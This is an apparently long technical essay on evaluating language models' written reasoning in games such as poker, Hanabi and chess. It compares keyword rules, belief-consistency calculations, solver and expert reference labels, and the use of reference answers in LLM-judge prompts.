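The equity part accepts words as well as numbers. The program converts "strong" to 70% equity, "marginal" to 50% and "weak" to 30%, then measures the distance from the calculated equity. An average error of 50 points or more scores zero. GPT-4o called its king and ten "marginal", which is only 10 points from the true 60%, so its estimate would score 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. It would get the same score if the program instead picked out "strong" from "not strong enough". Either way, GPT-4o would score well on equity even though its reasoning led it to fold a profitable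 hand.

The search for invented cards has a more basic problem, which is that it counts any card in the trace that is neither in the player's hand nor on the table. A hand in *Poker Arena* illustrates this. Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, and the shared cards were the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds. Kimi wrote that it had a queen-high flush and that only an opponent with the ace or king of hearts could have a higher one. The paper calls this a hallucination, on the grounds that Kimi needed another heart and had invented the ace and king.

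Kimi was right on both points. Its two hearts and the three on the table make a flush. It also mentioned the ace and king as cards an opponent might hold, as a player should when thinking about ranges. The mistake about the flush is in the paper's commentary, and the program that evaluates hands may have scored that part correctly. The false alarm about the ace and king comes from the scoring rule, so it will recur whenever a player names a card an opponent might hold. A better rule would count only cards that the player claims to hold or see on the table, but telling those apart from an opponent's possible cards requires some understanding of the sentence.

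Keyword tags are even cruder. In *Game Reasoning Arena*, Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025) sorted models' reasoning in Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and other small games into types by the words it contained. For example, "opponent" or "their move" indicates opponent modelling, "win" or "threat" winning logic, and "rule" or "strategy" rule-based reasoning. They found that Kimi K2 relied almost entirely on opponent modelling in Kuhn poker, and concluded that stronger models adapt their reasoning to the game.

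The tags can't support that conclusion for poker. It is hard to write about a two-player betting game without using the word "opponent", so a high share of opponent-modelling tags may show only that the traces mention the opponent. The Kuhn prompt also includes an instruction to think through the game "strategy", and a model that repeats the word could get a rule-based tag. None of the listed words covers pot odds, ranges or bluffing. The king-ten trace contains no listed word, so it would go uncategorised even though it discusses ranges, position and the pot. Because a tag records a topic, a false statement about an opponent gets the same tag as a true one.

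### Sorting decisions with a nine-rule program

Simple rules work better on the game situation than on the written reasoning. *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a Stanford project by Sattiraju, compared rules with a language model at labelling the skill that a poker decision tests. The decisions came from PokerBench, a set of 11,000 hold'em situations with a solver's action for each. Nine rules and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each sorted the decisions into the same eight skills, such as value betting, bluffing, catching bluffs and judging the price of a draw. The rules used the stage of the hand, the solver's action, the strength of the player's cards and whether the player had a draw.

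The two sets of labels matched on 72.7% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.666. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Since no poker expert labelled the decisions, the comparison doesn't show which set was right when they differed.

Sattiraju instead tested which labels were more useful for predicting the results of seven language models. A statistical model gave each player a separate ability for each skill and used these to predict whether it would match the solver's action on answers left out of the fitting. The rule-based labels improved the fit by 0.310 per answer over a baseline with one general ability, and Gemini's labels improved it by 0.278. (The unit is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result.)

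The gains over the baseline are less impressive than they look, because the baseline scored −0.883 per answer, worse than the −0.693 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. The comparison between the two sets of labels doesn't depend on the baseline, and it modestly favors the rules. Predictions based on the rules' labels gave the actual result a typical probability of 56%, against 55% with Gemini's labels.

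The rules also had an advantage, because the solver's action was one of their inputs and the aim was to predict whether players would match that action. For example, Qwen2.5-7B called so often that it did very well when calling was correct and badly otherwise. Sorting the decisions by the solver's action alone, without using any skills, gave a gain of 0.283, which was also slightly better than Gemini's. The skill labels did contain information beyond the solver's action and the stage of play. When Sattiraju shuffled the labels among decisions that shared both, the real labels fitted better than all 20 shuffled versions.

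This is good evidence that researchers don't need a language model to sort hands by type before grading. It provides little evidence about whether rules can grade reasoning, because neither set of labels describes anything a player wrote.

### Computing whether an action fits a belief

Dai and colleagues used a judge to rate consistency. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) replaced the judge's rating with a calculation. The player was asked to state its belief about the opponent's hidden cards as probabilities. A program then measured how far that belief was from the correct one, assuming an equilibrium opponent. It also checked whether the player's action was the best one if its belief was true.

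They tested three fairly small models (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. These games are small enough for a solver to find an almost exact equilibrium. Each model faced four opponents, including one that always bets and one that plays the equilibrium strategy. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands and were set to a temperature of 0, so they gave their most likely reply each time. The runs produced almost 1.2 million decisions.

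At each decision, the model first chooses an action. A second, separate request describes the same situation, without revealing the action, and asks for the probability of each hidden state. In Kuhn poker these are just the two cards the opponent could hold. The program then calculates the equilibrium posterior, which is the probability of each hidden state given the play so far if the opponent follows the equilibrium strategy. It compares the two sets of probabilities by total variation distance:

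TVD(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) is the probability the player gives to hidden state x, q(x) is its probability in the equilibrium posterior, and the sum covers every hidden state. The result is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. It equals the amount of probability the player would have to move to correct its belief.

In the earlier Kuhn example, a player with the queen faces a bet, and the equilibrium posterior is 75% king and 25% jack. If the model assigns 50% to each, the distance is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.75| + |0.50 − 0.25|) = 0.25.

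To test the action, the program finds the best response to the stated belief, which is the action with the highest expected value if the belief is true. If the game continues after the action, the program assumes equilibrium play from there. A player who believes the opponent has a jack half the time should call, because calling wins 0.50 × 4 − 1 = 1 chip on average and folding wins nothing. The program would therefore mark a fold as inconsistent, even though folding is an equilibrium action here. If the model had stated the correct 25% probability of a jack, calling and folding would have tied, and the program would have marked either as consistent.

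The chance level matters because when two actions are available and one is best, a player choosing at random will be consistent half the time. Kingston and colleagues calculate the chance level at each decision as the share of legal actions that are best responses. It averages 0.50 in Kuhn poker but only 0.12 in Liar's Dice, which offers up to 12 actions. Qwen's actions fitted its beliefs 63% of the time in Kuhn and 44% in Liar's Dice. The Liar's Dice result is more impressive because it is 30 points above chance on the decisions scored, compared with 13 for Kuhn.

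| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of stated beliefs from the equilibrium posterior | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Distance if the player gave every state equal probability | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Distance if the player never updated its first belief | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Share of actions that fit the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Chance level for that share | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

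All three models stated beliefs closer to the posterior than those of a player who always gives equal probabilities. But a player who kept its first correct belief and never updated it would have been closer still. The models did best at the start of a hand, when there is little to infer. On later decisions, their beliefs were 0.42 to 0.43 from the posterior, about as far as those of the player who never updated.

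OLMo's 0.390 is only 0.029 above the chance level of 0.361, so reporting it without that level could make it look like weak but real consistency. The evidence is weaker still when we exclude play that ignores the situation. Mistral, for example, always chose the same action in Leduc when it had the same options from the same seat, whatever its cards, so any agreement with its beliefs there is a coincidence. Kingston and colleagues therefore also report the margin over chance in match-ups where fewer than half the decisions ignored the situation. It was 0.19 for Qwen, 0.17 for Mistral and −0.04 for OLMo, though the last two figures are each based on only four match-ups.

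Across all usable match-ups, Qwen's actions fitted the equilibrium posterior (a margin of 0.19) about as well as they fitted its stated belief (0.18), so even Qwen's margin doesn't show that it acted on that belief.

Kingston and colleagues also set a rule for withholding belief scores, which they apply to each combination of model, game and opponent. They withhold a score if:

- there are fewer than 30 decisions to assess, or the program can't line up the stated belief with the posterior
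- the model keeps the same action and the same belief across a group of different situations in which the correct belief changes
- the model never sees two different situations with the same legal actions, so the previous test can't run

A withheld score still appears, with the reason next to it. The rule withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. It is fairly lenient, since a model fails only if both its action and its belief stay the same. Mistral's Leduc scores therefore passed even though its actions did not change.

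The calculation depends on an assumption about the opponent. Against the player that always bets, 50% king and 50% jack is the right belief in the queen example, because a bet reveals nothing about the card. The method would still put that belief 0.25 away from its calculated posterior. The belief prompt also tells the model to assume an opponent that can't be exploited, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent. A model could reasonably give a belief about one kind of opponent and then act against another, so some of the inconsistency may come from the prompts.

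The main limitation for grading traces is that the belief comes from a separate request. The method compares two outputs of the same model and does not evaluate the reasoning written before the action. A model could write an excellent trace and then state a careless belief, or the reverse. One extension would be to have the player write its probabilities inside the trace, in a fixed format like the one Lin and colleagues use, and run the same calculation on them. This would grade part of the trace itself, although the extra instruction might change how the player reasons.

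### What still needs a reader

A program can find a bet made with a weak hand, but it can't determine what the player hoped the bet would achieve. In one *Poker Arena* hand, Grok 4 held the ace of hearts and the eight of clubs, and the flop was the ten and two of diamonds and the three of spades. Grok wrote that the flop had missed its hand completely and bet 40 chips to make its opponent fold. DeepSeek called. The turn card was another two, Grok bet 105, and DeepSeek folded. The cards and bets would be the same if Grok had overrated its ace and bet in the hope of a call. Only its written reasoning shows that it was bluffing. A keyword search for "bluff" would be a poor substitute for reading that reasoning, because players also use the word when they suspect an opponent of bluffing.

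Grok justified its second bet by writing that "nits fold to repeated aggression". A nit is a player who enters very few pots. *Poker Arena* presents Grok's statement as an opponent read worth the full 2 points, which requires an observed tendency. Grok may have been describing something it had seen DeepSeek do, or applying a general rule to a player it had classified as cautious. Deciding between these requires interpreting what Grok meant, so the judge should do it.

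A program can separately check whether the read was true by counting how often DeepSeek had folded to a second bet in earlier hands. If DeepSeek had called eight of ten such bets, the read would be wrong.

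## Getting reference labels from solvers and experts

To check a judge's grades, researchers need reference labels, which are verdicts on the same traces from a solver or a human expert. A solver can label the action and many of the numbers behind it, but an expert has to label the reasoning.

### What a solver can and can't label

For each decision, a poker solver can return how often equilibrium play uses each action, what each action is worth, the range each player would hold, and a hand's equity against the opponent's range. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) collected more than 250 million decisions with labels like these from a commercial solver and used the data to write rules that help language models predict the solver's mixed strategies.

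In one of their hands, the player held the ten of diamonds and the nine of clubs on a flop of eight, six and five. The player bet and the opponent raised. A simple pot-odds calculation suggests that calling loses money, but the solver calls 63% of the time, reraises 37% and never folds. One reason is that a seven would give the player the best possible straight.

GPT-5.5 correctly described the hand as a straight draw with two cards higher than the flop, then put 88% of its probability on folding. The solver's figures show that folding is wrong, but not which step in the reasoning was faulty. Graded against those figures alone, a model that called because it misread the hand as a completed straight would get full marks. As Wang and colleagues point out, a solver's table of frequencies and values doesn't explain why two similar hands should be played differently.

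Researchers can't rely on players' online posts for sound explanations either. Wang and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on discussions from the poker forum Two Plus Two. It learned to use terms such as "range" and "blocker" (a card that makes certain opposing hands less likely) but didn't apply them reliably.

### Why one solver action is a poor label

The simplest label is the solver's most frequent action. If the equilibrium strategy is to bet 55% of the time and check 45%, the label is "bet". A player following that strategy would match the label only 55% of the time, while a player who always bets would match it every time, even though an attentive opponent could exploit the habit.

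The "wrong" action in this example loses no expected value. If betting were worth more than checking, the player would gain by betting more often, so the 55/45 mixture wouldn't be an equilibrium. Apart from solver error, any two actions that an equilibrium strategy uses in the same situation must therefore have the same expected value, a condition game theorists call indifference.

Drawing the label at random from the solver's mixture doesn't help, because always choosing the most likely action earns a higher average reward than following the mixture. Dai and colleagues drew labels this way when training ToolPoker, a model that can query a solver as it plays, with a reward of +1 for matching the sampled action and −1 otherwise. In the 55/45 example, an equilibrium player would match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and earn 0.01 on average, while a player who always bets would earn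 0.10.

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a single action as the label for each of the 11,000 decisions that Sattiraju later sorted by skill. The labels for the 1,000 decisions before the flop come from GTO Wizard, and those for the 10,000 after it come from a solver called WASM-Postflop. Action accuracy is the share of decisions on which a model chooses the labelled action. Exact match is stricter and also requires the right bet size.

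Zhuang and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only decisions where the solver chose one action more than 50% of the time. The 55/45 decision would still pass this filter, and an equilibrium player would be marked wrong on it 45% of the time. Readers can't tell what score perfect play would earn without knowing how mixed the decisions are. GPT-4's action accuracy of 65.5% is hard to interpret on its own for this reason, and some of its "errors" may not have lowered its expected winnings.

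Zhuang and colleagues also balanced the labels, since a model that always folded would otherwise have scored close to 90%. In the published benchmark, folds, calls and checks each make up 25% of the labels, and bets and raises make up the rest. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model errs in ordinary play.

Single-action labels can still distinguish models of very different strength. Zhuang and colleagues trained a Llama model on similar decisions and saved copies at three stages, with action accuracies of 61%, 70% and 81%. In matches of 50,000 hands, the more accurate copy won each time, by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands. The labels are much less suitable for deciding whether a particular trace reached an acceptable action.

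### Three better labels

**Value loss** is the gap in value between the chosen action and the best one. If a player mixes actions, the average loss weights each action's loss by how often the player chooses it. Researchers should state the unit, because losing half a big blind matters more in a pot of 5 big blinds than in a pot of 100.

**Distance between action distributions** measures how far a player's action frequencies are from the solver's. Kingston and colleagues used total variation distance for beliefs, and it also works for actions. Wang and colleagues instead average the differences in probability over the legal actions.

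**Membership of the near-best set** is a yes-or-no label. It accepts every action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best.

Suppose that betting and checking are worth the same in the 55/45 example, and moving all in costs 2 big blinds. The table compares four players:

| Player | Matches "bet" | Average value loss | Total variation distance | Actions in the near-best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
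| Bets 55%, checks 45% | 55% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always bets | 100% | 0 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Always checks | 0% | 0 | 0.55 | 100% |
| Bets 55%, moves all in 45% | 55% | 0.9 big blinds | 0.45 | 55% |

Scoring players by whether they match "bet" gives the equilibrium player and the reckless player the same score. Scoring by distance separates those two, but it doesn't separate the reckless player from the one that always bets. Scoring by value loss separates the reckless player from the other three, who all get the same score.

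The same conflict appeared when Wang and colleagues trained several small models to imitate the solver. One model matched the solver's frequencies more closely than another (an average distance of 0.068 against 0.087) but lost more value per decision (0.55% of the pot against 0.44%).

The ten-nine hand shows how large the difference can be. GPT-5.5 put 88% of its probability on the wrong actions, a total variation distance of 0.88. But the solver valued the hand at only 3% of the pot. If folding counts as zero, as it usually does in solvers, folding 88% of the time would lose less than 3% of the pot. Wang and colleagues report the distance as 0.585, which is close to the maximum of 0.667 for three legal actions.

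For a single trace, value loss and the near-best set are the most useful labels, because distance compares distributions and most traces end in one action. Even a player who follows the 55/45 equilibrium mixture exactly would get a distance of 0.45 when judged on a single bet. To measure distance fairly, researchers can ask the model to state its probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, or give it the same decision many times and count its actions. Counting won't work at temperature 0, where the model gives nearly the same reply each time.

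Distance is the better label for a player's overall strategy, because a player can build a bad strategy out of choices that each cost nothing. In *A Pile of Non-Mistakes*, the professional player Phil Galfond (2026) describes someone who learns from a solver that a frightening bluff is worth the same as folding, and so always folds. After many such choices, the player bluffs too rarely and a sharp opponent notices.

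Measuring distance also detects improvements that are missed when only the most frequent action is compared. The rules written by Wang and colleagues cut the average distance from 0.211 to 0.100 across eight language-model set-ups, and raised agreement on the most frequent action from 57% to 76%. In 230 cases, the models chose the solver's most frequent action under all three prompts that the researchers compared, so a single-action label would have scored the answers as equally good. But adding a contrast with similar hands to the prompt cut the distance in those cases from 0.125 to 0.076.

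The margin for the near-best set should be at least as large as the solver's error. Wang and colleagues' solver has a "Nash distance" below 0.3% of the pot, meaning a player could gain very little by deviating from its strategy. A gap of 0.1% of the pot between two actions is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The 0.3% describes the strategy as a whole, so values at rarely reached decisions may be less accurate.

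Researchers may also want to sort mistakes into bands, such as "small mistake" and "large mistake", as the chess site Lichess does. A reply in its forum thread *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* quotes the site's code, which labels a move an inaccuracy, a mistake or a blunder when it lowers the player's winning chances by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 respectively. Poker researchers would have to choose their own cut-offs, and should do so before they see the judge's grades.

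### The assumptions inside a label

A solver's answer is correct only for the game as entered, so each label should include the ranges, stack sizes, permitted bet sizes and number of players.

The correct label often depends most on the opponent's range. In the earlier Kuhn example, the label for the queen is "either" against an equilibrium opponent, "fold" against one that never bluffs and "call" against one that bets every jack, even though the cards and the bet are the same.

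The solver's ranges also assume equilibrium play earlier in the hand. If a language model plays a hand it should have folded before the flop, the solver's range may not contain that hand. The researcher then has to add the hand to the range and solve again, or leave the decision unlabelled.

Labels that assume equilibrium play can penalise a player for deliberately exploiting a weak opponent. Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory and Poker Solvers Part Two* explains that solver solutions teach players how to avoid being exploited, which doesn't by itself teach them to exploit others. When Claude reraised in *Poker Arena* because Player 4 had been folding too often, the raise might have lost value against an equilibrium opponent but made money against the real one. Researchers can give such a decision two labels, one against equilibrium play and one against the opponent's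 measured habits. The second label is easiest to get when the opponent is a program whose strategy they can inspect.

Zhuang and colleagues ran into a related problem when their best Llama model played GPT-4. GPT-4 often bet into the player who had raised before the flop. This bet is rare in equilibrium play, so the Llama model had seldom seen it in training. GPT-4 won all 15 hands in which it made the bet, and it won the match by 22 bb/100 despite a much lower PokerBench score. But the match lasted only 1,000 hands. If results varied as much as Burch and colleagues found, the standard error would be about 41 bb/100, so GPT-4 may have been lucky.

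Bet sizes are hard to label because no-limit players can bet any amount, while solvers usually consider only a few sizes. If the solver allows bets of half the pot or the whole pot and the model bets 70% of the pot, rounding to the nearest permitted size gives a quick label but may value the bet wrongly. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, got much better results by solving the rest of the hand again after an unexpected bet. Re-solving requires care, because Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, showed that solving the end of a game separately can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games.

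A game can also have several equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the first player may bluff with the jack at any rate from never to one time in three, as long as they bet the king three times as often. Suppose the solver returns the equilibrium with no bluffs. A player who bets one jack in four and three kings in four is also playing perfectly, but a distance label would mark both frequencies as errors. Value loss avoids this problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value.

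Even that guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players. An equilibrium strategy may lose if the other players follow different equilibria, and two players can hurt a third without intending to. Wang and colleagues used hands from six-player tables but labelled only decisions made after the flop with two players left. That would be a sensible limit for *Poker Arena*'s seven-player games too, although the ranges would still depend on how all seven had played earlier in the hand.

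### Hanabi needs a stated convention

In Hanabi, a move that works very well with one partner can fail badly with another, because players rely on conventions, or shared agreements about what a hint means beyond its literal content. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes a miniature version of Hanabi in which either of two signals can stand for either of two actions. The two possible codes work equally well, but a player trained with one may fail with partners trained on the other. A solver could label either code as perfect play, so its label for a single signal means little without the partner's strategy.

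Literal information isn't enough either, because players can agree on extra meanings for hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the exact probability that a played card would fail, using only the hints and the visible cards. In one example, the hints show that a card is red or blue and ranks from two to five. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 are playable. The player can't see eight of the copies that match the hints. Each is equally likely to be the card, and three are playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. But if the players have agreed that such a hint means "play this card", playing it may be nearly safe.

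Across 9,017 plays by human pairs, cards failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The card that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card that people actually played failed 5.3% of the time. A label based on literal safety would therefore mark many good plays as mistakes. (The games come from a site whose community teaches a detailed convention system, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference.)

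Using one strong program as the reference has a different weakness, which is that the program may rarely use conventions that humans use. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of moves from a Hanabi agent playing with itself. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, studied agents trained with the same method. The most advanced averaged 24.16 points out of 25, against 18.52 for the humans in their data. But it hardly used a convention that those humans occasionally used, in which a player gives a colour hint on one card to get their partner to play another. Plays made right after a colour hint on a different card were 2.6% of the humans' plays and 0.3% of the agent's. A trace that correctly explained this convention could look wrong when compared with the agent's moves. The agent's higher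 score also shows that using more conventions doesn't necessarily make a player better, so a trace shouldn't get a better label just for using them.

A better approach is to give every player and grader the convention in advance. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) gives players the first level of a published system called the H-group conventions. Its main measure is the score with independently created partners that follow the same conventions. An expert could then label whether a player's trace shows a correct interpretation of a hint under those rules, while a program checks the literal facts.

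Even a stated convention leaves room for judgement. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) warns that the H-group conventions for Hanabi are "not a single strategy", so a reference label for the game should allow for several acceptable moves. The paper's tests include playing 1,000 games with programs trained to imitate human players, and predicting what people did in unseen games.

Researchers should also check where existing labels came from. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) provides a rating for every candidate move in its Hanabi dataset, but a language-model judge produced those ratings. Agreement with them would show that two models give similar ratings, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human experts.

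### Collecting expert labels

All 20 of the GPT-5 traces in Dai and colleagues' sample received perfect scores. They interpreted this as strong agreement with human judgement, but a judge that gave every trace a 2 would have passed the same test. A useful sample needs traces that deserve low and middling scores, with labels that people assign before seeing the judge's scores.

A good playing record helps in choosing expert graders, but it is hard to verify because luck can hide a professional's edge for hundreds of thousands of hands. Researchers can instead give candidates a short test on the game they will grade, using decisions where the solver finds a large value loss and reasoning traces with known factual errors. An expert in six-player no-limit hold'em may be a poor grader of two-player limit hold'em. Hanabi graders also need to know the convention the players were using.

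Experts shouldn't have to supply exact frequencies, because the solver can provide them. That leaves the expert free to assess whether the reasoning makes sense. *Why I'm More Exploitable Than You* (Galfond, 2026) describes solver output full of mixed strategies, such as one hand that bets 67% of the time and another that bets 35%, and players who memorise these numbers through drills.

At least two experts should grade each trace without seeing each other's labels or the judge's score. The researcher should also hide the model's name, the result of the hand and any cards the player couldn't see, because this information may lead an expert to mistake a lucky call for a clever one.

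It is best to collect the labels in two rounds. In the first, experts see the situation and the trace, grade each criterion separately, and quote the passage that decided each grade. In the second, they see the solver's output and may revise their grades. Keeping both sets of grades shows how often experts changed them after seeing the solver's output, and whether they began to grade the reasoning by the action it led to.

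A third expert should review the traces on which the first two disagree and write down the reason for the final label. The original labels are still useful, because how often the humans agree with each other helps put the judge's agreement with them in context. Some cases have no single answer. For example, both 0 and 1 are defensible scores for the consistency of the king-ten trace, so the final label can accept either.

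A random sample from a strong model may contain few bad traces, so researchers should look for them. One plan is to divide traces by reasoning (poor, middling or good) and by action (near-best or much worse), then aim for 30 in each of the six groups. A quick first reading can sort the candidates before the experts assign the actual labels. Researchers should record how common each group was in the original set of traces, so that they don't mistake the balanced sample for the model's normal output.

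The most informative traces combine a near-best action with poor reasoning, as when the imagined model calls with ten-nine because it misreads its hand as a straight. If a judge gives such traces high marks, it may be grading the action rather than the reasoning. Traces that combine mostly sound reasoning with a poor action are useful too. For example, a model might get the cards, the pot odds and the opponent's likely range right, then choose a costly action because of one bad assumption about later betting.

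The sample should also include traces that sound expert but are wrong. Dai and colleagues give an example from a Qwen model they had trained to imitate professional reasoning. The model held a queen in Leduc hold'em, the shared card was a king, and it could fold, check or raise. It wrote that equilibrium play "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0", cited the solver's regret tables and called. There was no bet to call, and the prompt contained no regret tables.

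### Checking the labels themselves

Labels also need checking. Dai and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5-3B hand as a decision to fold followed by a raise, but the trace they print argues for raising. Someone labeling from the description would give it 0 for consistency, while someone who read the trace would give it 2. If the description were used for the reference label, a judge that correctly gave the hand a 2 would appear wrong.

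The trace also contains other errors. The model wrote that the small blind was the only bet and suggested raising to 4 chips. But the pot held 6 chips, including 2 from the model's own big blind, so the opponent had already raised to 4.

Folding wasn't obviously correct either. Calling would have cost 2 chips for a final pot of 8, so the model needed 25% equity. Ten-two has roughly 40% against a random hand, though less against the hands an opponent would raise. Only a solver run with a stated range could settle whether to fold, and the paper doesn't report one for this hand.

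An example of ToolPoker's training data contains two more errors. The query to the solver lists raising, folding and checking as the legal actions, but the final answer is "call". The text also gives each player's contribution to the pot as 10 chips, while the query gives 6. A short program could catch both errors by checking that every labelled action is legal and that the trace, the query and the game record agree. Researchers should also store each label with the exact trace it describes, and have a second person reread a sample of these pairs.

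### When the expert and the solver disagree

The researcher should first check whether the expert's answer and the solver's output are based on the same assumptions, such as stacks, ranges and bet sizes. If the expert had a weak opponent in mind, the researcher can solve the decision again with that opponent's habits and keep the result as a separate label.

The next thing to consider is the size of the difference. If the expert prefers checking and the solver values betting at 0.1% of the pot more, both actions belong in the near-best set. The two labels may also describe different things, such as a single decision and the player's overall strategy. For example, solver output may correctly show that skipping one bluff loses no expected value, while an expert correctly objects that the player skips every bluff.

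If a large gap remains after these checks, the label for the action should normally come from the solver, at least in a two-player game it can solve accurately, while the label for the reasoning should still come from the expert. In the ten-nine hand, a trace might calculate the pot odds correctly and then fold because it ignores what the hand could win later. The calculation deserves credit for accuracy, the strategic argument loses marks, and the fold is scored by the value loss the solver calculates.

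Sometimes two labels conflict and neither can be shown to be wrong, especially when several players are left in the hand. The researcher should then keep both labels, mark the case as disputed, and report the judge's results with and without disputed cases.

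## What the judge is shown and how it is asked

The solver figures behind the reference labels can also go into the judge's prompt, where they help it notice errors. But if the prompt includes "folding loses 1.4 chips", the judge will agree with a label that calls the fold a mistake, and this agreement is no evidence that it can evaluate the fold itself. Researchers should therefore supply facts such as pot odds and equity, but leave out the verdict they will test the judge on.

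### Supplying computed facts

A judge that plays poker badly can't be relied on to spot a wrong equity figure. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used by Dai and colleagues, also played in their matches and lost 205 chips in 100 hands of limit hold'em to a program that approximates equilibrium play. A hundred hands is a small sample, but the result gives little reason to trust the model's unaided judgment of another player's equity.

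The best evidence on giving the judge a reference answer comes from business and finance. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 questions on maths and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then judged the responses with no reference answer, one the judge had written itself, or one from an expert. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between three of the judges and the experts, split by whether the judge could answer the question.

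| Judge | Had answered the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without help, the judges were close to useless on questions they couldn't answer themselves. When given an expert's answer, even the small Qwen model judged better than GPT-4o did without one. Newer models can answer more questions, but they still get many poker questions wrong. GPT-5.5 put 88% of its probability on folding the ten-nine hand that the solver never folds, so it would be a poor unaided judge of a trace about that hand.

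The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer. It fell to 0.21 with an expert's answer that people had edited to contain a mistake. A reference from a solver run with the wrong range or stack size could lower agreement in the same way.

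A judge may also ignore a correct reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it marked responses that matched the new reference as wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem in the judges that had it.

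Solver output often contradicts ordinary poker intuition, so it is worth testing before the main study whether the judge follows the facts it is given. A researcher could state in the prompt that king-ten has 20% equity and add a trace that says the same. A judge that follows the supplied facts will mark the claim as true.

### Engine analysis for chess judges

Chess engines supply the same kind of information as a poker solver, although chess has no hidden cards. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained language models to find the best move in chess puzzles. They rewarded one version only for good moves, and the other for both good moves and checkable claims in its reasoning, such as a move's winning chances. A program compared these claims with analysis from the engine Stockfish.

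The models trained only on moves wrote free-form reasoning that the program couldn't parse, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges to compare the two versions. The judges received a short summary, in words, of Stockfish's analysis. It listed the five best moves and any forced checkmate, and described how the analysed move compared with the best one, for example "similar to best move".

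Each judge scored traces from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion. Relevance is whether the trace discusses sensible moves and gives reasons specific to the position. Completeness is whether it follows through on each move it raises, clarity is whether its claims are specific, and fluency is whether it is well written. The table compares scores, averaged over the judges, for versions that chose the best move about equally often (51% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 54% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B).

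| Criterion | Qwen3-8B, moves only | Qwen3-8B, moves and claims | R1-Distill, moves only | R1-Distill, moves and claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.50 | 2.86 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| Completeness | 2.30 | 3.24 | 1.86 | 3.32 |
| Clarity | 2.43 | 3.75 | 1.99 | 3.39 |
| Fluency | 3.10 | 3.83 | 3.16 | 3.73 |

Models that play equally well can evidently write reasoning of very different quality. But some of the difference may come from format. The clarity prompt rewards specific figures such as win rates, and training on claims taught the models to print a win rate for every move they considered. None of the four prompts instructs the judge to check whether the figures are true, and two instruct it not to. A trace full of invented win rates could therefore score well. The evidence that training on claims made the figures more accurate comes from the program, in a separate comparison of models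 that all used the checkable format.

All three judges gave the claim-trained models higher overall scores, but they disagreed about how good the traces were. GPT-4o gave the claim-trained R1-Distill traces an average clarity score of 4.62, while Gemini gave them 2.97 and Opus 2.57. Gemini also tended to give very high relevance scores when there was a checkmate to find and very low ones otherwise.

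To validate the grades, one person scored 50 traces on the same criteria. The rank correlation between that person's scores and Opus's, where 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.89 for relevance, 0.83 for clarity, 0.81 for fluency and 0.69 for completeness. Kim and colleagues chose traces that covered the full range of scores. Such traces are easier to rank than traces of similar quality. They report no human check of the grades from GPT-4o or Gemini.

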